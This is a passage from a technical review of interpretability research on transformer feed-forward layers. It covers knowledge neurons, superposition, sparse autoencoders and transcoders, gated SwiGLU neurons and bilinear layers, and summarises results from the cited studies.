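| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The Paris cell in Qwen2.5-7B responds to the city's name in several languages. Some other cells may respond mainly to the last word of a name, since "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" have the same top neuron, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". Nearly all the cells are in the first six layers, and they affect various facts about their subjects. Yona and colleagues see them as access points to knowledge spread across the rest of the network.

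Other recent studies have weakened the original idea that each fact has a fixed set of neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) reports that many facts have no such set, because the relevant neurons change with the wording of the question. Accounting for this improved the erasure of facts from LLaMA3-8B by 8% and 9% over two earlier methods. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranked neurons both by how well their activity predicts a fact and by the effect of switching them off. The two rankings agreed on the responsible neuron in only one of five models.

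Researchers still use knowledge neurons as a practical tool, including in two studies that don't require a neuron to hold a whole fact. In *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, Wang, Chen and colleagues used them to track whether models recall the facts they need while reasoning, and found that strengthening recall improved the reasoning. *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) extends the search to a model that also processes images, and finds neurons whose suppression affects the chosen knowledge more than other knowledge.

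### Telling a stored fact from a contribution

If switching off a neuron reduces recall of a fact, that is weak evidence that the neuron stores the fact. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) shows that disabling as few as three neurons can cripple a model with billions of parameters. In three models with 70 billion parameters, disabling such critical neurons reduced scores to zero on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, and also on mathematics and programming. Researchers therefore have to check the effect on other facts, and the choice of facts matters. For a neuron that seems to store Michael Jordan's sport, four questions would distinguish the main possibilities.

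| Role of the neuron | Jordan's sport | Jordan's birthplace | Tim Duncan's sport | Ireland's capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stores Jordan's sport | Worse | Same | Same | Same |
| Recognises Jordan | Worse | Worse | Same | Same |
| Promotes basketball | Worse | Same | Worse | Same |
| Keeps the model working | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The Obama cell in Qwen2.5-7B seems to recognise a person, and the baseball neuron in Pythia seems to promote a sport. Dai and colleagues' suppression test on BERT can't distinguish these roles because it measured only the probability of the fact they had used to select the neurons.

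The results should also hold for new phrasings, and the neuron's value should affect the answer, as well as its activity. If the value stores Jordan's sport, replacing it should change the answer to every question that depends on that sport, while a control edit to another active neuron should not. No neuron in these studies has passed all these tests.

A negative result would be harder to interpret, because a model may have several complete copies of a fact. Researchers would have to switch off groups of neurons and see whether the fact disappears before other facts do. However, Chughtai and colleagues found that several contributions can add up to a correct answer without any of them being decisive, so removing a group can destroy a fact that no single neuron in it stored. To show that the neurons hold separate copies, researchers would have to restore each neuron on its own and find that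 it is enough to bring the answer back.

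## Neurons or learned features as the key-value pairs

Most of the tests so far looked for patterns and facts in single neurons. If a pattern corresponds to a combination of neurons instead, the layer could still be a memory, but its entries would not be the rows and columns of its weight matrices. Many researchers therefore train a second network to find such combinations, which they call features. In 2025, Ye and colleagues found only small differences between these features and ordinary neurons on standard tests. But some of those tests gave high scores to random networks, so the small differences could mean either that neurons are good units or that the tests are poor.

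### Why a neuron may be the wrong unit

The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so features have some reason to line up with individual neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) therefore calls the neurons a privileged basis, but notes that features often don't line up with them.

For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) studied a transformer with a single block and 512 feed-forward neurons. One of its neurons responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A neuron that responds to several unrelated kinds of input is called polysemantic.

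A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the networks represented the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the networks arranged all five in a pentagon, with 72 degrees between neighbours.

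The pentagon shows why rarity matters. Suppose each feature has a direction of length 1, and we read a feature by taking the dot product with its direction.

| Active features | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 | Reading 4 | Reading 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19 | 0.62 | 0.19 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

When only feature 1 is active, subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying ReLU leaves only feature 1's reading above zero. When features 1 and 3 are both active, the highest reading is for feature 2, which is absent. The arrangement therefore works only if features rarely occur together. This problem is less severe in spaces with more dimensions, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

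In a feed-forward layer, superposition would spread each feature over many neurons and involve each neuron in many features. No single first-layer row would then be the key for a pattern, which is a serious objection to the per-neuron reading, though not to the per-layer reading. (Overlap also limits how many pairs the second matrix can store.)

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) looked for superposition in seven Pythia models by training classifiers that could use only a few neurons. In the early layers, many neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences, and a phrase such as "social security" corresponded to a combination of these neurons. In the middle layers, some neurons seemed to respond to just one broad property, such as whether the text is Python code, though Gurnee and colleagues caution that they can't prove this. The objection therefore seems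 strongest for early layers.

Neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, however. Bricken and colleagues give an example with four equally common contexts, A, B, C and D, each followed by a different token. The network has one neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron is on only for A, the network can predict A's token with certainty but splits its probability equally among three tokens in the other contexts, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron is on for both A and B, the network always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training would therefore favour the neuron with two unrelated triggers, even though no feature is spread over several neurons.

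### Transcoders are wider key-value layers

A sparse autoencoder is a network that converts a vector from inside a model into a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the vector from the list. Each number is the activation of one feature. Bricken and colleagues used this method to extract 4,096 features from the 512 neurons they studied. They had a language model describe what activates each feature or neuron and use the description to judge which tokens that feature or neuron promotes. The judgements were right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

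An autoencoder's output is a copy of its input, so it doesn't describe how a feed-forward layer gets from its input to its output. A transcoder does, because it receives the layer's input and learns to produce the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

TC(x) = W_dec z + b_dec

and train it to minimise

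‖FF(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ

The first term penalises differences from the original layer. The second penalises activity, so that few features are active at once, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Apart from the penalty, this is an ordinary feed-forward layer. Row i of W_enc is a key, zᵢ is its coefficient and column i of W_dec is its value. A transcoder is thus a substitute key-value layer that has more pairs but uses fewer at a time. Ye and colleagues used one for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B. It has 16,384 features, about 89 of which are active on an average token, and approximates a layer with 9,216 neurons.

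Researchers can sometimes interpret a transcoder's keys without running the model on any text. Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of one key from the first layer of GPT-2 Small with every token embedding. The highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of Polish and other European surnames. They also compared 50 transcoder features with 50 autoencoder features, without knowing which were which, and judged 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. They didn't include the model's own neurons in the comparison.

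### Neurons and features on the same tests

Ye and colleagues made the missing comparison in every layer of five models: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, GPT-2 and Pythia-70M. They used SAEBench, a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, and treated each neuron as if it were a feature. The main tests were:

- **Explained variance:** how closely one can reconstruct the layer's output from the features.
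- **Sparse probing:** how well a classifier can predict a property of a text from a few features.
- **Absorption:** how often the feature for a simple property, such as starting with "S", misses some cases and leaves them to more specific features. Lower is better.
- **Automated explanation:** how well GPT-4o can predict from a description whether a text activates the feature.
- **Spurious correlation removal:** whether switching off features for one property, such as gender, stops a classifier from using it to predict another, such as profession.
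- **RAVEL:** whether one can edit one attribute of something, such as Japan's continent, without changing others, such as its capital.

The neurons were tested in three forms. The plain version uses all the activations, and the top-k version keeps only the ten largest for each token. The normalised version rescales every value vector to length 1 and multiplies its coefficient by the original length, which made almost no difference. The table gives the results for layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B.

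| Test | Autoencoder | Transcoder | Neurons | Top 10 neurons | Random model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.699 | 0.637 | 1.000 | 0.160 | 1.000 |
| Sparse probing | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.827 | 0.768 | 0.798 |
| Absorption | 0.087 | 0.025 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Automated explanation | 0.782 | 0.790 | 0.710 | 0.772 | 0.679 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.170 | 0.104 | 0.041 | 0.045 | 0.004 |
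| RAVEL, other attributes unchanged | 0.985 | 0.940 | 0.952 | 0.943 | – |
| RAVEL, target attribute changed | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.009 | – |

The autoencoder did somewhat better on sparse probing and automated explanation, and the neurons did better on absorption. With all of the methods, edits almost never changed the target attribute. Ye and colleagues put little weight on spurious correlation removal, where scores varied widely with the number of features switched off. The pattern was similar in Llama-3.1-8B, where neurons scored 0.876 on sparse probing and the autoencoder 0.879.

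Neurons are the layer itself, so they reconstruct its output perfectly and require no extra training. But perfect reconstruction requires all 9,216 of them. The top ten neurons are almost as easy to explain as the autoencoder's features, but they account for only 16% of the variance. This comparison puts the neurons at a disadvantage, since the autoencoder had about 100 active features per token.

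One of the researchers also classified 50 randomly chosen units of each kind, based on the ten texts that activated each unit most, without knowing where the unit came from.

| Units | Superficial pattern | Concept | No clear pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 6 | 8 | 36 |
| Top-k neurons | 9 | 9 | 32 |
| Autoencoder features | 6 | 9 | 35 |
| Transcoder features | 16 | 11 | 23 |

The transcoder had the most interpretable features, but most of its lead came from superficial patterns such as particular words or punctuation. Many neurons had no clear pattern, whereas annotators in the study by Geva and colleagues found a pattern for every key, though in a different model and by a looser standard.

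### High scores for random networks

The random model's results make several of the other scores less impressive. On sparse probing, trained neurons beat random ones only narrowly, and the autoencoder beat trained neurons by even less. The random model also had almost no absorption, so the trained neurons' score of zero is not evidence that they represent anything well. Scores on the automated explanation test are hard to interpret too. As Ye and colleagues describe the test, only two of the 14 texts for each feature activate that feature, so labelling every text as inactive would score 0.86, more than any method in the table.

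Autoencoders can also find apparently interpretable features in models with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. In many settings, the explanation scores were similar. But features from the random models tended to respond to only one or a few tokens, while those from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers. A random network still gives different tokens different vectors, which is enough to produce features that are easy to describe.

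Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made parts of the autoencoder random. Their restricted autoencoders scored 0.87 on automated explanation and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained ones. In the least restrictive version, each value vector had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. This still leaves room to learn, because a vector can reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with a direction perpendicular to its starting one.

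Their experiment with artificial data is more convincing. They built vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. All four types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct its data fairly well even when most of its features are wrong.

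### How many transcoder features are neurons?

A more direct test compares a transcoder's key-value pairs with those of the layer it imitates. Ye and colleagues matched each transcoder value in layer 13 of Gemma-2-2B with the most similar neuron value. For 66% of transcoder features, the cosine similarity was below 0.3, so they had no close counterpart. Only 3.2% had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.9. In the other direction, 41% of neurons had no close counterpart among the transcoder's features.

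Ye and colleagues couldn't tell whether the unmatched features were simpler parts of polysemantic neurons, as superposition would predict, or artifacts of the transcoder. Many of these features represented concepts, but the random baselines suggest that this alone doesn't show that the model uses them.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a much larger overlap by counting how often features are active. They examined 13 public transcoders and called a feature a neuron feature if its key and value each had a similarity of at least 0.6 to those of the same neuron. The models have gated layers, so each neuron's key is an approximation that combines two input vectors. Two-thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, neuron features made up only 8.9% of the transcoder's features but 63.8% of its activity. In the 27-billion-parameter version, they accounted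 for 82.8% of the activity. Neuron features were much less common in early layers, where Gurnee and colleagues had found the most superposition.

Two further experiments suggest that neuron features are the part of a transcoder that best reflects the original layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared how the outputs of the layer and the transcoder respond to small changes in the input, using a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder and the neuron features alone each scored about 0.3, while all the other features together scored about 0.05.

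They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had a million features, only 22,000 had a close match in the other, and about half of those were neuron features. When each had 32,000 features, 9,800 had a match, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With one of the two training methods, many of the remaining features stayed close to their random starting directions, so their instability may partly reflect poor training.

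Neurons also do well in tests of which units a model needs for a task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* notes that earlier comparisons had treated the coordinates of the layer's output as "neurons", although these have no privileged status. Using the hidden activations instead made the set of units needed for verb agreement in Llama-3.1-8B about 100 times smaller. With a better method of choosing them, neurons did as well as the same number of autoencoder features.

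Transcoders have a clearer advantage for very specific patterns. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and chose the best single unit for each. The text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases, compared with almost none for neurons. Yet classifiers that used neurons still scored 0.988 out of 1 at detecting the phrases, so a high probing score doesn't show that any single neuron is specific to the phrase. The transcoder's advantage also depends on its training method. For Qwen 3 4B, the share was 2.6% with one method and 21.7% with another.

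Some learned features look like the combinations of neurons that superposition predicts. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 are active, but none is specific to the colour. The transcoder has features that combine two to four neurons and respond specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski consider this preliminary evidence that transcoders can separate the meanings of polysemantic neurons, but they are unsure to what extent the original model itself represents such features.

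## Gated layers: two input vectors for every neuron

The Gemma, Llama and Qwen models in the previous sections all have gated feed-forward layers. Each neuron in these layers has two input vectors, so the original definition of a key no longer identifies a single vector. A neuron's coefficient can also be negative, in which case the layer subtracts the neuron's value instead of adding it.

### The formula and the models that use it

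*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (Ge, Yang and Nie, 2026) traces the design to gated linear units, which Yann Dauphin and colleagues used in convolutional language models in 2017. Noam Shazeer put several variants into transformer feed-forward layers in 2020. Two of them, SwiGLU and GeGLU, outperformed ordinary layers with ReLU or GELU and became standard.

In a SwiGLU layer, every neuron has a gate vector gᵢ, a linear input vector uᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. Leaving out biases, the layer computes

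FF(x) = Σᵢ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = Swish(x · gᵢ) × (x · uᵢ)

Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

The first dot product, x · gᵢ, is the gate score, and the second, x · uᵢ, is the linear score. Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU. Swish(z) is close to z when z is large and positive and close to zero when z is very negative, but in between it dips below zero, to a minimum of about −0.28. GeGLU has the same formula with GELU in place of Swish.

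Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen, Yi and Google's PaLM models use SwiGLU, while Google's Gemma models use GeGLU. The third matrix would raise a layer with 4d neurons from 8d² parameters to 12d², so designers often reduce the number of neurons to compensate. For example, the larger test model of Ge and colleagues has d = 384 and 1,024 neurons, or 8d/3, which brings the total back to 8d². Such a layer has a third fewer values than an ungated layer with the same number of parameters, but a more complex condition for retrieving each one.

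The names of the two branches vary between papers. The branch with Swish is usually called the gate, but Ye and colleagues call it the key and call the linear branch the gate. Ge and colleagues call the linear branch the value branch, although in the memory interpretation the values are in the output matrix.

### One gate score, two opposite outputs

If a neuron has gate vector (1, 0) and linear input vector (0, 1), its gate score is the first number in the input and its linear score is the second.

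| Input | Gate score | Swish of gate score | Linear score | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 |
| (2, −3) | 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 |
| (−1, 3) | −1 | −0.27 | 3 | −0.81 |
| (−1, −3) | −1 | −0.27 | −3 | 0.81 |
| (−5, −3) | −5 | −0.03 | −3 | 0.10 |

The first two inputs match the gate vector equally well, but the neuron adds 5.28 times its value for one and subtracts 5.28 times its value for the other. A ReLU neuron can only add its value. The fourth input points away from both vectors but still produces a positive coefficient, because the two numbers multiplied to get it are both negative.

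The sign of a value is also arbitrary. Reversing both the linear input vector and the output vector flips the signs of the coefficient and the value, so the layer's output stays the same. The top tokens of a value, which were a guide to its content in ungated models, may therefore be the tokens that the neuron usually suppresses. In *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, Sebastian Gerstner and Hinrich Schütze faced this problem when sorting the neurons of OLMo-7B into prediction and suppression neurons. The output vector alone does not determine which type a neuron is, so they guessed the usual sign of the coefficient from the angle between the gate and linear vectors, a method they describe as not very trustworthy.

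Ye and colleagues count a neuron as active only when its coefficient is positive. In their gated models, a neuron with a large negative coefficient therefore counts as inactive, even though it subtracts a large multiple of its value. Texts that produce such coefficients don't appear among the neuron's examples.

### Three candidates for the key

One option is to stop requiring a single key vector for each neuron. Liu and colleagues, in their search for neurons related to truth, call the product of the two branches the "key activation" and treat it as the coefficient of the value. The layer's output is still a sum over neurons of each value times its coefficient. The per-layer reading and rank-one editing need no change, because neither depends on how the layer computes its coefficients.

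But the product doesn't measure how well the input matches any one vector. In a ReLU neuron, moving the input in the direction of the key always raises a positive coefficient fastest. In a gated neuron, the direction that raises the coefficient fastest is

Swish′(x · g)(x · u) g + Swish(x · g) u

where Swish′ is the slope of Swish. With scores of 2 and 3, this comes to 3.27g + 1.76u. With scores of 2 and −3, it is −3.27g + 1.76u, so a better match with the gate vector now lowers the coefficient. Oh and colleagues use this kind of direction, averaged over many inputs, as a neuron's effective key. They report ungated models first because the average gate value in a gated neuron can be negative, in which case the weights alone may give the wrong sign.

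Liu and colleagues found that the coefficients are also hard to treat as matching scores in practice. They gave models multiple-choice questions paired with each possible answer. The correct answer tended to produce the highest coefficient for some neurons and the lowest for others. Even for the neuron that best picked out correct answers on PIQA, the coefficients for correct and incorrect answers overlapped so heavily across questions that no fixed threshold separated them, although ranking the answers within a question by coefficient was informative.

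A second option is to call the gate vector the key and let the linear branch set the strength and sign. This fits how a closed gate works. With a gate score of −5, even a linear score of 30 gives a coefficient of only about −1, while with a gate score of 5 it gives about 149. But when both scores are positive and large, the two vectors are almost interchangeable, since gate and linear scores of 5 and 3 give a coefficient of 14.9, and scores of 3 and 5 give 14.3. A more serious difficulty is that the same gate match can bring back the content or its opposite, depending on the sign of the second vector's score, whereas in an ordinary memory the key determines which content comes back.

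The third option treats the neuron as a conjunction that responds only if both vectors match. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons that support this reading and call the mechanism double checking. Two vectors can be at right angles and still both point partly towards the same concept. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) each have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with (1, 1). A neuron that used (1, 0) for both its gate and its linear vector would have a large positive coefficient for inputs anywhere in the right half of the plane. If its linear vector were (0, 1) instead, large positive coefficients would occur only in the upper right quarter, so the neuron could detect the concept more precisely.

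A true conjunction would produce a coefficient of zero when one of its conditions fails, but this neuron produces a large negative one in the lower right quarter, where the gate matches and the linear vector does not. Treating the neuron as a conjunction therefore describes only some of its outputs, and so does treating the gate as the key. Only the product of the gate and linear terms is correct for every input, but it no longer gives each value a key to compare with a pattern in the text.

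### A neuron that promotes "again"

In *GLUScope*, Gerstner and Schütze (2026) built a tool that treats the four combinations of signs separately. They ran OLMo-7B on just over 20 million tokens of its training data, counted how often each combination occurred for every neuron, and saved the 16 most extreme examples of each.

One neuron in the last layer shows why this is useful. Its output vector points towards "again", and its gate and linear vectors both point away from it. The gate and linear vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.72, so their scores would have the same sign about 75% of the time if inputs were spread evenly in all directions. But the gate score was positive and the linear score negative for 67.7% of tokens. Real inputs are evidently far from evenly spread, so the angle between the two vectors doesn't predict the signs of this neuron's scores.

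| Gate score | Linear score | Effect on "again" | What the strongest examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Promotes it | No obvious pattern |
| Positive | Negative | Suppresses it | The next word is often an adverb such as "meanwhile" or "instead" |
| Negative | Positive | Suppresses it | No obvious pattern |
| Negative | Negative | Promotes it | "Again" is a likely next word, as after "once" |

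The last combination occurred for 17.3% of tokens and has the clearest meaning. When the residual stream already favours "again", both scores are negative, so their product is positive and the neuron favours "again" further. Swish never falls below −0.28, so these coefficients are fairly small, at most 1.58. The neuron's most extreme coefficients are 3.48 and −5.12, so a list of its top positive or negative examples would not have shown this pattern.

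Gerstner and Schütze did not switch the neuron off, so they only inferred its effect on the model's predictions from its weights and activations. The example still contradicts the common assumption that Swish behaves like ReLU in practice, because a ReLU gate would output zero in the cases that are easiest to understand.

### How often values resemble inputs

Gerstner and Schütze had earlier classified neurons without running any text through a model, by comparing the directions of each neuron's three vectors. Their threshold was a cosine similarity of 0.5. For the gate and output vectors, only the absolute value of the similarity matters, because reversing the linear and output vectors together would change its sign without changing what the neuron does.

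| Linear and output vectors | Gate and output vectors aligned | Gate and output vectors not aligned |
|---|---|---|
| Similar (0.5 or more) | Enrichment | Conditional enrichment |
| Opposed (−0.5 or less) | Depletion | Conditional depletion |
| Neither | Proportional change | Orthogonal output |

Suppose a direction in the residual stream stands for "review" as the next word. An enrichment neuron detects this direction and strengthens it, while a depletion neuron detects it and removes some. In a conditional enrichment neuron, the gate responds to something else, such as a sign that a verb comes next. When the gate is open, the neuron strengthens whatever evidence the linear vector detects for or against "review". A conditional depletion neuron weakens that evidence instead. A proportional change neuron has the "review" direction in its gate and output vectors, and the linear score determines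 how much of that direction the neuron adds or subtracts. Orthogonal output neurons write in a direction that neither of their input vectors detects.

They applied the scheme to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Their counts for OLMo-7B, given below, include neurons whose gate and linear vectors don't have the angle typical of the class.

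| Class | Neurons in OLMo-7B | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% |
| Conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% |
| Proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% |
| Conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% |
| Depletion | 847 | 0.2% |
| Enrichment | 260 | 0.1% |

These alignments are far too strong to be accidental, because independent random vectors with 4,096 entries, the length in OLMo-7B, typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02. Compared with that figure, 0.5 is a demanding threshold, and many neurons classed as orthogonal may be far from orthogonal. Their cosine similarities often form clusters centred above or below zero.

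The mix of classes varies with depth. In Llama-3.2-3B, 25% of all neurons belong to one of the five classes with an alignment, but the share reaches 50% in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of the aligned neurons do conditional enrichment. That class dominates the early-middle layers of all 12 models, while depletion becomes more common in the last few layers. Some models have exceptions at particular depths. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, hardly any of the layers after it, and then about 25% of each layer from around 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion peaks at 17% of neurons in layer 9 of 16.

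Gated models seem to do more strengthening in their early layers than ungated models do. In GPT-2, neurons that write against their own input vector are mostly in the earlier layers, and the token detectors that Voita and colleagues found in OPT's early layers also suppress their own tokens. However, the classes describe what a neuron does when its gate is open. When the gate score is slightly negative, Swish reverses the sign, and a conditional enrichment neuron weakly removes what it would otherwise strengthen. *GLUScope* also reports a strong negative correlation between a neuron's linear-output similarity and how often its gate score is positive. The neurons that look most like strengtheners therefore tend to have gates that are open least often, so weights alone can't show how much they strengthen on balance.

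Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the conditional enrichment neurons in early-middle layers add related information about a subject, such as something about Dublin when the subject is "Ireland". This would make the neurons part of the first stage of recalling a fact, but they had not tested the idea by disabling the neurons. The idea is compatible with the geometry of the weights. If the linear and output vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.6, only 36% of the output vector's squared length lies along the linear vector, and the other 64% could supply new content.

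### Case studies from the last layers

For a closer look, they chose one neuron from each class in the last four layers of OLMo-7B, each with an output vector that clearly promotes or suppresses a small set of tokens.

| Class | Main token | Effect in the most extreme example | Where the example occurs | Size of coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | review | Promotes it | After the description of an e-book | 13.75 |
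| Conditional enrichment | well | Promotes it | After "Oh" | 18.63 |
| Depletion | again | Suppresses it | Before "Meanwhile" | 5.12 |
| Conditional depletion | these | Promotes it | After a remark about changing social media | 12.79 |
| Proportional change | when | Promotes it | Before "as soon as" | 6.14 |
| Orthogonal output | there | Promotes it | After "here or" | 14.41 |

The name of a neuron's class doesn't reliably show whether the neuron promotes its main token. The gate and linear vectors of the conditional depletion neuron both point towards words such as "today" and away from "these". When the text is about present times, the neuron promotes "these", which could begin the phrase "these days", though technically it does so by removing evidence against "these". Its classification is also borderline, because the similarity between its gate and output vectors is −0.4992 and a slightly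 lower threshold would have made it an ordinary depletion neuron.

The proportional change neuron illustrates the sign problem. Its output vector points away from "when", so it promotes the word through a negative coefficient. The coefficient is negative if "when" is absent from the residual stream but other words about time are present. If those words are absent too, the coefficient becomes positive and the neuron suppresses "when" further.

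Some neurons in the orthogonal class are closer to the original idea of a key with separate stored content. The gate and linear vectors of one neuron in layer 29 both respond to "YouTube", and its output vector lowers "YouTube" and raises words such as "views" and "channels". Another, in layer 30, is active on "Massachusetts" and promotes "Institute", presumably because of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Gerstner and Schütze describe most of these additional analyses as quick and based on the weights, and they noticed these neurons partly because the neurons responded to particular names. The examples show that such pairs exist in gated models, but not how common they are. They also provide little evidence about the large group of conditional enrichment neurons in earlier layers, whose vectors are harder to translate into tokens.

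### Why gating helps training

If gated layers perform better because two vectors can detect patterns more precisely than one, that would support reading them as a better kind of key. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers*, offer an explanation that doesn't depend on what the vectors detect. They analysed very wide two-layer networks near the start of training, using a quantity called the neural tangent kernel. For two inputs x and x′, the kernel K(x, x′) measures how much a training step on one changes the network's output for the other. Adding a gate changes it to approximately

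K(x, x′) × (x · x′) / d

For inputs whose entries have a mean square of 1, the extra factor is about 1 when x and x′ are the same and close to zero when they are unrelated. If their cosine similarity is 0.1, a training step on one input changes the output for the other about a tenth as much as it would without the gate.

The number of training steps needed to reach a given error grows roughly in proportion to the kernel's condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of K values for all n training inputs. For random Gaussian inputs and ReLU, Lyu and colleagues prove that the condition number grows like n/d without a gate and like n/d² with one. Gated networks should therefore fit their training data faster.

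In experiments that included GPT-2 and an image model, gated and ungated networks with the same training loss had similar gaps between their performance on training data and on new data, so the main benefit of gating seems to be faster training rather than better generalisation. Reduced interference between examples would be useful in a memory, but the theory assumes random gate vectors, which don't yet match any meaningful pattern. The theory doesn't describe what the vectors learn later, so the success of gating isn't evidence for or against the idea that trained gates work as keys.

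### Does a better match have to produce a stronger response?

Reading the gate as a matching score assumes that a better match should let more through. Swish has this property for positive scores, because it keeps rising without limit. Ge and colleagues tested whether language models need it by training small models with a different gate, called MemGLU:

gate(z) = c₀ tanh(z) / cosh(z)

The function rises until the score reaches about 0.88, then falls back towards zero. The constant c₀, about 0.6 or 0.7 depending on the model, gives the function's outputs the same average size as Swish's at the start of training.

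| Gate score | Swish | MemGLU before scaling by c₀ |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | −0.24 | −0.26 |
| −0.88 | −0.26 | −0.50 |
| 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.26 |
| 5 | 4.97 | 0.01 |

With MemGLU, an input that matches the gate vector extremely well produces almost no output, yet the models learned about as well as with SwiGLU. Loss on new text was 0.11% lower than with SwiGLU at 9 million parameters and 0.12% higher at 30 million. At each size, all three pairs of training runs differed in the same direction. These models are tiny, and the smaller ones had learned little about language, with a perplexity of around 300. The larger ones, with a perplexity of about 35, are a more informative test, but even their results are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

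Models trained with SwiGLU depended on high gate scores. When Ge and colleagues changed the gate's output for scores above 0.88 without retraining the models, the loss rose.

| Change for gate scores above 0.88 | Rise in loss, 9M | Rise in loss, 30M |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the output at 0.62 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Let the output fall smoothly | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| Set the output to zero | 0.40 | 0.96 |

In the 30-million model, holding the output constant raised perplexity by about 13%, while setting it to zero multiplied perplexity by 2.6. Whether the gate matched was therefore much more important than how well it matched, although the strength of the match also carried some information. Ge and colleagues found that only 5% of gate scores in this model were above 0.88, but that these accounted for 55% of the sum of the squared coefficients. With MemGLU, 4% of scores were above 0.88, and they accounted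 for 9% of the sum.

In a trained SwiGLU model, then, it is reasonable to treat a high gate score as a strong match, provided one also checks the sign of the linear score. The MemGLU results suggest that the network learns this pattern because of Swish, rather than because predicting text requires it. Predicting text may not require a one-sided gate either. MemGLU gives equal and opposite outputs for scores of 0.88 and −0.88, so inputs that point away from the gate vector can have as large an effect as inputs that point towards it. Since the experiment changed both the positive and the negative side of the gate, it can't show how the models would have done with only one change.

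## Bilinear layers: keys as quadratic forms

Removing Swish from a SwiGLU layer leaves a bilinear layer, in which each neuron's coefficient is its gate score times its linear score. Coefficients can still be negative, but the formula is simple enough that we can combine all the neurons in a layer and calculate which input directions affect a chosen output. These directions are another candidate for the layer's keys.

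### One neuron

For a neuron with gate vector g and linear input vector u, written as columns, the coefficient is

m = (g · x)(u · x) = xᵀSx, where S = ½(guᵀ + ugᵀ)

The expression xᵀSx is a quadratic form, a sum of products of two entries of x, weighted by the entries of S. The outer product guᵀ would give the same coefficient, but it can assign different weights to x₁x₂ and x₂x₁, which are the same number. Averaging guᵀ with its transpose makes these weights equal without changing any output. The resulting matrix S is symmetric, so its eigenvalues are real and one can choose its eigenvectors (the directions that S only scales or reverses) to be perpendicular.

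A ReLU neuron compares the input with one direction, whereas a bilinear neuron has a nonzero coefficient only if the input has a component along both g and u. Reversing the input changes the sign of both scores, so x and −x give the same coefficient. Breslow (2026) points out in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that swapping g and u doesn't change the coefficient, nor does doubling one and halving the other. Applying Swish to one of the scores breaks both symmetries. It therefore makes sense to ask which vector is the key in SwiGLU, but not in a bilinear layer.

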